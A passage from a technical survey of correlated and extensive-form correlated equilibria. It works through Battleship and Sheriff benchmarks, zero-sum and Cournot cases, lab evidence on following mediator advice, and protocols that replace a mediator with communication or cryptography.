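Correlation can raise the total payoff as well as divide it differently. Suppose that player 2 can also opt out, and that each player gets 3 if either of them does. Each pure equilibrium of the second stage gives one player only 2, and the mixed equilibrium gives both players less than 2. The players therefore never both enter in a Nash equilibrium, and the total is 6. If a coin toss after entry selects one of the two pure equilibria, each player expects 4.5 from entering, and the total is 9.

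The other source of gains is hiding information from a player who would exploit it, as the password does in the signalling game. The harder the password is to guess, the more the professor can gain.

### Battleship

Examples this small may be unrepresentative. *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* introduces two larger games and computes the EFCEs with the highest total payoffs.

In Battleship, each player secretly places ships on her own grid, and the players then take turns firing at each other's grid. A player gains the value of every ship she sinks and loses $\gamma$ times the value of every ship of hers that is sunk. In the smallest version, each grid is a row of three cells, and each player has one ship, which fills one cell and is worth 1. Each player gets two shots. Player 1 shoots first, and the game ends when a ship sinks or the shots run out. With $\gamma=2$, a sinking gives one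 player 1 and the other −2, so the players' total payoff is highest when every shot misses.

In the best Nash equilibrium, both players place their ships and shoot at random. With a mediator, they often miss on purpose:

| | Nash | EFCE |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sinks player 2's ship | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Player 2 sinks player 1's ship | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| Both ships survive | 1/9 | 5/18 |
| Player 1's payoff | −1/9 | −1/9 |
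| Player 2's payoff | −7/9 | −11/18 |
| Total | −8/9 | −13/18 |

Peace becomes two and a half times as likely, and player 2, who is worse off because he shoots second, receives the whole gain.

The mediator recommends a random cell for each ship, so it knows where the ships are if the players obey. It tells player 1 to fire first at a cell that contains player 2's ship with probability 2/27. She could fire at another cell and hit with probability 25/54, but if she misses, player 2's next envelope contains the location of her ship, and he sinks it. Sinking it is in his interest, so this threat is more credible than the incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game.

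The same threat applies to the later shots. The table shows a player's expected payoff from obeying and from firing at another cell that might contain the ship, if the player has obeyed so far.

| Shot | Chance that the recommended shot hits | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from firing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first | 2/27 | −1/9 | −11/18 |
| Player 2's first | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Player 1's second | 2/5 | −1/5 | −1/5 |
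| Player 2's second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For example, if player 2 ignores the advice to miss with his first shot, he has an even chance of winning 1 or losing 2, so he expects −1/2. If he obeys, player 1 sinks his ship with probability 2/5, and otherwise he has an even chance of sinking hers, so he expects −4/5 + 3/10 = −1/2 and is indifferent between the two. The mediator cannot make player 1's second shot any less dangerous either, because player 1 is also indifferent.

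The benefit of correlation grows as losing a ship becomes worse for its owner. The best Nash equilibrium stays the same, but in the best EFCE the probability of peace approaches 1/3, and the players become equally likely to sink each other's ship. *Power of Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019) notes that calling what happens to disobedient players "punishment" is slightly misleading, since the mediator filled all the envelopes before play began.

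### Sheriff

The other benchmark is a simplified version of the board game *Sheriff of Nottingham*. A smuggler secretly loads between 0 and $n_{\max}$ illegal items. She then offers the sheriff a bribe of 0, 1 or 2, and he accepts or refuses. The offer and answer may be repeated for several rounds, but only the last round counts.

If the sheriff accepts, he gets the bribe, and the smuggler gets 5 per item minus the bribe. If he refuses, he inspects the cargo. The smuggler then pays him 1 per item, or he pays her 1 if the cargo contains nothing illegal.

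The total rises only when goods get through, since all the other payments are transfers. But the sheriff can get 1 per item by inspecting and at most 2 from a bribe, so he lets the cargo pass only if he expects no more than two items on average. The total therefore cannot exceed 10 in an EFCE.

The payoffs below are for the equilibria with the highest totals, and the smuggler's payoff comes first. The Nash column covers the game with one round of bargaining, and its values follow directly from the rules.

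| Largest cargo | Nash, one round | EFCE, one round | EFCE, two rounds | EFCE, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| 5 | 0.81, 0 | 2.28, 1.26 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| 10 | 0.82, 0 | 1.76, 0.93 | 7.26, 1.82 | 8, 2 |

With room for only one or two items, the players don't need a mediator. The smuggler fills her cargo and offers a bribe of 2, and the sheriff accepts. With room for five, this arrangement fails, because a smuggler who expects to get through would load all five. In the Nash equilibrium, she offers no bribe, loads five items with probability 1/6 and otherwise loads none, and the sheriff lets her pass with probability 6/31.

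With two rounds, the mediator can use the first bribe as a password. It recommends a load of two items and puts the password in the envelope that the smuggler opens after loading them. If she loads five instead, she has to guess the password from three possible bribes, and the sheriff inspects her cargo if she gets it wrong. She then expects

$$\tfrac13(25-2)+\tfrac23(-5)=\tfrac{13}{3}\approx 4.33,$$

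which is less than the 8 she gets by obeying. If she can load ten items, the same gamble is worth (48 − 20)/3 ≈ 9.33, so this plan fails and the best payoffs are a little lower. A third round allows nine passwords, and the gamble is then worth (48 − 80)/9 ≈ −3.56. Offers that have no direct effect on the payoffs thus allow the players to reach the highest possible total.

This password only lets the sheriff check whether the smuggler followed the mediator's advice about what to load, whereas the password in the signalling game gives him information about a type assigned by chance.

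Having players commit to the whole plan at the start can allow a higher total payoff than an EFCE, in which they receive recommendations one move at a time. In the version of Sheriff that Farina and colleagues used to compare coarse equilibrium concepts, this commitment raised the highest total payoff by about half over the EFCE.

### Games in which correlation adds nothing

Aumann noted in 1974 that correlation cannot improve payoffs in two-player zero-sum games. Each such game has a value $v$. By randomising, player 1 can get at least $v$ on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can keep her average payoff to at most $v$ whatever she does. Either player could ignore the mediator and do this, so their expected payoffs in a correlated equilibrium must be exactly $v$ and $-v$.

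The argument also covers zero-sum game trees with an EFCE, coarse or communication mediator, but it fails for two other concepts in this literature. An all-knowing Bayes mediator can tell one player the other's secrets, which changes how much each can secure. An AFCE can give a payoff different from the value, because a player's separate agents may fail to coordinate. The one-player game where the mediator recommends Out twice becomes zero-sum if we add an idle second player who gets the negative of player 1's payoff. The value for player 1 is then 1, but the AFCE gives her 0.

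Forges and Ray also describe a class of "strategically zero-sum" games, identified by Moulin and Vial, in which correlation cannot improve on Nash payoffs. One way to construct such a game is to add a bonus to each player's payoff in a zero-sum game that depends only on the other player's action, which leaves everyone's incentives unchanged. In a correlated equilibrium, each player's overall frequencies of play must be optimal for the zero-sum game, since the opponent could otherwise exploit them. If the players kept those frequencies but randomised independently, they would be in a Nash equilibrium and would expect the same payoffs, bonuses included.

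In a Cournot oligopoly, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Liu proved in 1996 that the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium if demand is linear and each firm has a constant cost per unit. With two firms, the reason takes only a few lines. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the recommended outputs, which we assume are positive, and let the price minus the unit cost be $12-q_1-q_2$. Firm 1's best response to what it has heard is

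$$q_1=\tfrac12\big(12-\mathbb{E}[q_2\mid q_1]\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[q_2\mid q_1]=12-2q_1 .$$

The covariance of the two outputs must then be −2 times the variance of $q_1$ and, by the same reasoning for firm 2, −2 times the variance of $q_2$. But a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in absolute value, so both variances are zero. The mediator can only recommend the Nash outputs of 4 each, which give each firm a profit of 16. Both firms would earn 18 if each produced 3, but neither would obey that recommendation.

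In 1997, Neyman extended Liu's result to a large class of potential games, in which a single function gives the amount any player gains by changing her own action. Commitment can still help in some games where ordinary advice cannot. Forges and Ray cite work by Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta on symmetric two-player games, including some models of duopoly and public goods, where coarse correlated equilibria improve substantially on Nash equilibrium but correlated equilibria do not improve on it at all.

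### Do people follow the advice?

All these payoffs assume that players follow recommendations whenever doing so is optimal. The evidence Forges and Ray review is fairly encouraging for simple one-shot games. Duffy and Feltovich's subjects followed about 75% of recommendations in chicken when the plan was a correlated equilibrium, and Cason and Sharma also found that people follow recommendations that are in their interest.

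Incentives explain only part of this behaviour. Bone and colleagues used a version of chicken in which two cautious players get 14 each, two bold players get 2 each, and a lone bold player gets 17 while the other gets 11. One of their mediators chose with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player is cautious. If the other player obeys this mediator, obeying raises a player's expected payoff by 3, whether the recommendation is "bold" or "cautious". Yet subjects followed 75% of the recommendations to be cautious and 65% of those to be bold.

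Anbarci and colleagues found that people were less willing to follow advice when it led to more unequal payoffs or when they lost less by disobeying. Duffy, Lai and Lim found that more people coordinated when the mediator named an action than when it used a code for one, although in theory the form of the message makes no difference.

Coarse correlation did much worse. Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta offered subjects a plan much like the one in Moulin and Vial's game. Fewer than 10% of pairs accepted it, although about 70% of subjects accepted a lottery with the same payoffs when they decided individually. One possible reason is that each player "wins" in only one of the three outcomes. So the large theoretical gains from commitment may be hard to obtain in practice.

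*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested a mediator who also receives reports. Two players divide a resource worth 1, and each privately knows whether she is strong or weak. If they fight, the resource shrinks to $\theta$. Two players of the same strength then split what is left, while a strong player facing a weak one takes all of it. The players send private messages to the mediator, who either recommends a division or refuses to mediate, in which case they fight.

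Suppose that $\theta=0.7$ and half of all players are strong. A strong player expects (0.7 + 0.35)/2 = 0.525 from fighting an unknown opponent, so she would reject an equal split, but she would accept it if she thought her opponent was strong with probability at least 4/7. The mediator can create this belief by recommending an equal split to two strong players and only sometimes to a strong player and a weak one. The mediator also sometimes refuses to mediate when a player claims to be strong, which removes a weak player's reason to lie. In theory, this makes peace more likely than direct talk can.

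In the laboratory, subjects were significantly more honest with the mediator than with each other, as the theory predicts. But peace was no more frequent with the mediator, even though a computer carried out the optimal plan and the subjects knew the plan. Casella and colleagues found that people's departures from the best equilibrium lowered their own payoffs only slightly but caused a lot of conflict. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player's belief that her opponent is also strong falls below 4/7, and she does better by rejecting every equal split. The same mediator also allows other equilibria in which peace is less frequent.

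The best plan in Battleship has a similar weakness, since three of its four shots leave the player indifferent between obeying and deviating. Maximising the total usually uses up all the slack in the obedience conditions. A cautious designer could keep some slack by accepting a slightly lower total. In Aumann's game, under the plan that gives each player 5 instead of 5.25, a player who hears "Top" strictly prefers to obey, because obeying yields 4 on average and deviating yields 3.5.

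None of these experiments tests the features that make sequential correlation different, such as advice that arrives only after a commitment.

### Replacing the mediator with talk

Players sometimes don't need a mediator. In the opt-out game, they can toss the late coin themselves if they can talk after player 1 enters. Each says "heads" or "tails" at the same time, and they play Bottom and Left if the words match and Top and Right otherwise. If one player chooses her word at random, the words match with probability 1/2 whatever the other says, so the other cannot bias the toss.

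This gives both players the same information, which is not enough for Aumann's (5, 5). *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* notes that two players with no private information can achieve only lotteries over Nash equilibria by talking alone. Private recommendations require drawing a combination of actions that nobody sees in full, which additional players can make possible.

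*Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2002) illustrates the idea with three players and three equally likely combinations of actions, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player 3 is meant to learn only her own action.

1. Player 1 secretly picks two random shuffles of the numbers, and player 2 secretly picks a number. The first shuffle turns player 2's number into the number of the chosen combination. Neither of them can tell which combination this is.
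2. Player 1 tells player 2 the combined effect of both shuffles, which reveals nothing about the first shuffle alone. Player 2 applies it to his number and sends the result to player 3.
3. Player 1 sends player 3 a key that turns this result into her action.

For example, if player 2 picks 2, the first shuffle might turn it into 3 and the second might turn 3 into 1. Player 3 receives "1" and uses the key to look up her action in combination 3.

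Player 2 could, however, send a false number and make player 3 take the wrong action. In Gerardi's full scheme, three players therefore send each message to a fourth, who believes the majority, so a single liar has no effect. With at least five players, this scheme reproduces, in sequential equilibrium, every correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. If players have private types, it also reproduces the communication equilibria, provided that the payoffs and type probabilities are rational numbers and every combination of types is possible.

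Bárány and Forges showed in the early 1990s that four players are enough to replace the mediator with conversation, if the result only has to be a Nash equilibrium. In Bárány's scheme, a player who receives two different messages stops the conversation, and the others punish whoever lied. But it may not be in the players' interest to report the lie or carry out the punishment.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* reduces Gerardi's requirement from five players to four. More generally, it covers equilibria in which no group of up to $k$ players can gain by deviating together, and it requires more than $3k$ players, or more than $4k$ if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. The proof uses "paranoid" beliefs. If a group notices something odd, it assumes that outsiders sent improper messages only to its members and are still honest with one another, so it believes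 it can't stop them from carrying on as planned.

These numbers cannot be improved in general. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) proves that when conditions of this kind fail, some games with a mediator have equilibria that the players cannot reproduce by talking to each other.

Schemes that draw from a finite list can produce only rational probabilities. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* removes this limit for five or more players by mixing rational distributions. For example, the probabilities $\sqrt2/2$ (about 0.707) and $1-\sqrt2/2$ (about 0.293) are a mixture of (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4) with weights of about 0.914 and 0.086. If players learned which distribution was in use, their expected payoffs would change and they might disobey their recommendations. So three players divide up the probabilities and encrypt the recommendations,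 and two others make the random draws and deliver the results without being able to read them.

The result is only a Nash equilibrium, and players have to choose and send exact real numbers. It also matters little to a designer who wants the highest total payoff, because the linear program for the best correlated equilibrium always has a rational solution when the payoffs are rational.

### Two players and cryptography

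With only two players, cryptography can take the place of the missing participants if neither player has enough computing power to break the codes. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proposed such a protocol for correlated equilibria in 2000. It guarantees only that no feasible deviation brings more than a negligible gain, so the protocol may still rely on empty threats.

Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, explain why subgame perfection, the usual remedy, does not carry over to these protocols. It requires a player to do as well as possible after every sequence of messages. But for any coded message, some program happens to contain the answer, so no realistic strategy is optimal every time. They instead define a *threat-free* equilibrium, which rules out a suboptimal response only if another player could gain by provoking a better one.

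Their protocol meets this standard for mixtures of Nash equilibria, as long as no other such mixture gives both players more. This includes a coin toss between two ways of coordinating, even if the players have to speak in turn, because one player can send her choice in coded form and reveal it after the other has answered. But it excludes Aumann's (5, 5), which gives both players more than any mixture of Nash equilibria, so requiring the extra credibility rules out the equilibria for which two players most need a mediator.

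| Source | Players needed | What the players can reproduce | Kind of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bárány; Forges | 4 | Rational correlated equilibria; communication equilibria | Nash |
| Gerardi | 5 | The same, if every combination of types is possible | Sequential |
| *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* | 4, or more than $3k$ against groups of $k$ | Sequential equilibria with a mediator | Sequential |
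| *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* | 5 | Correlated and communication equilibria, including irrational ones | Nash |
| Gradwohl and colleagues | 2, with limited computing power | Undominated mixtures of Nash equilibria | Threat-free Nash |

These results concern games in which players talk first and then act once. In a general game tree, talking has a limit that neither more players nor better cryptography can remove. A mediator who receives reports can imitate any conversation, so any outcome players can reach by talking is also a communication equilibrium outcome. Players therefore cannot reach the password outcome in the signalling game by talking, because it is not a communication equilibrium outcome. Cryptography could seal the student's envelopes, but somebody would still have to check her type before giving her the key.
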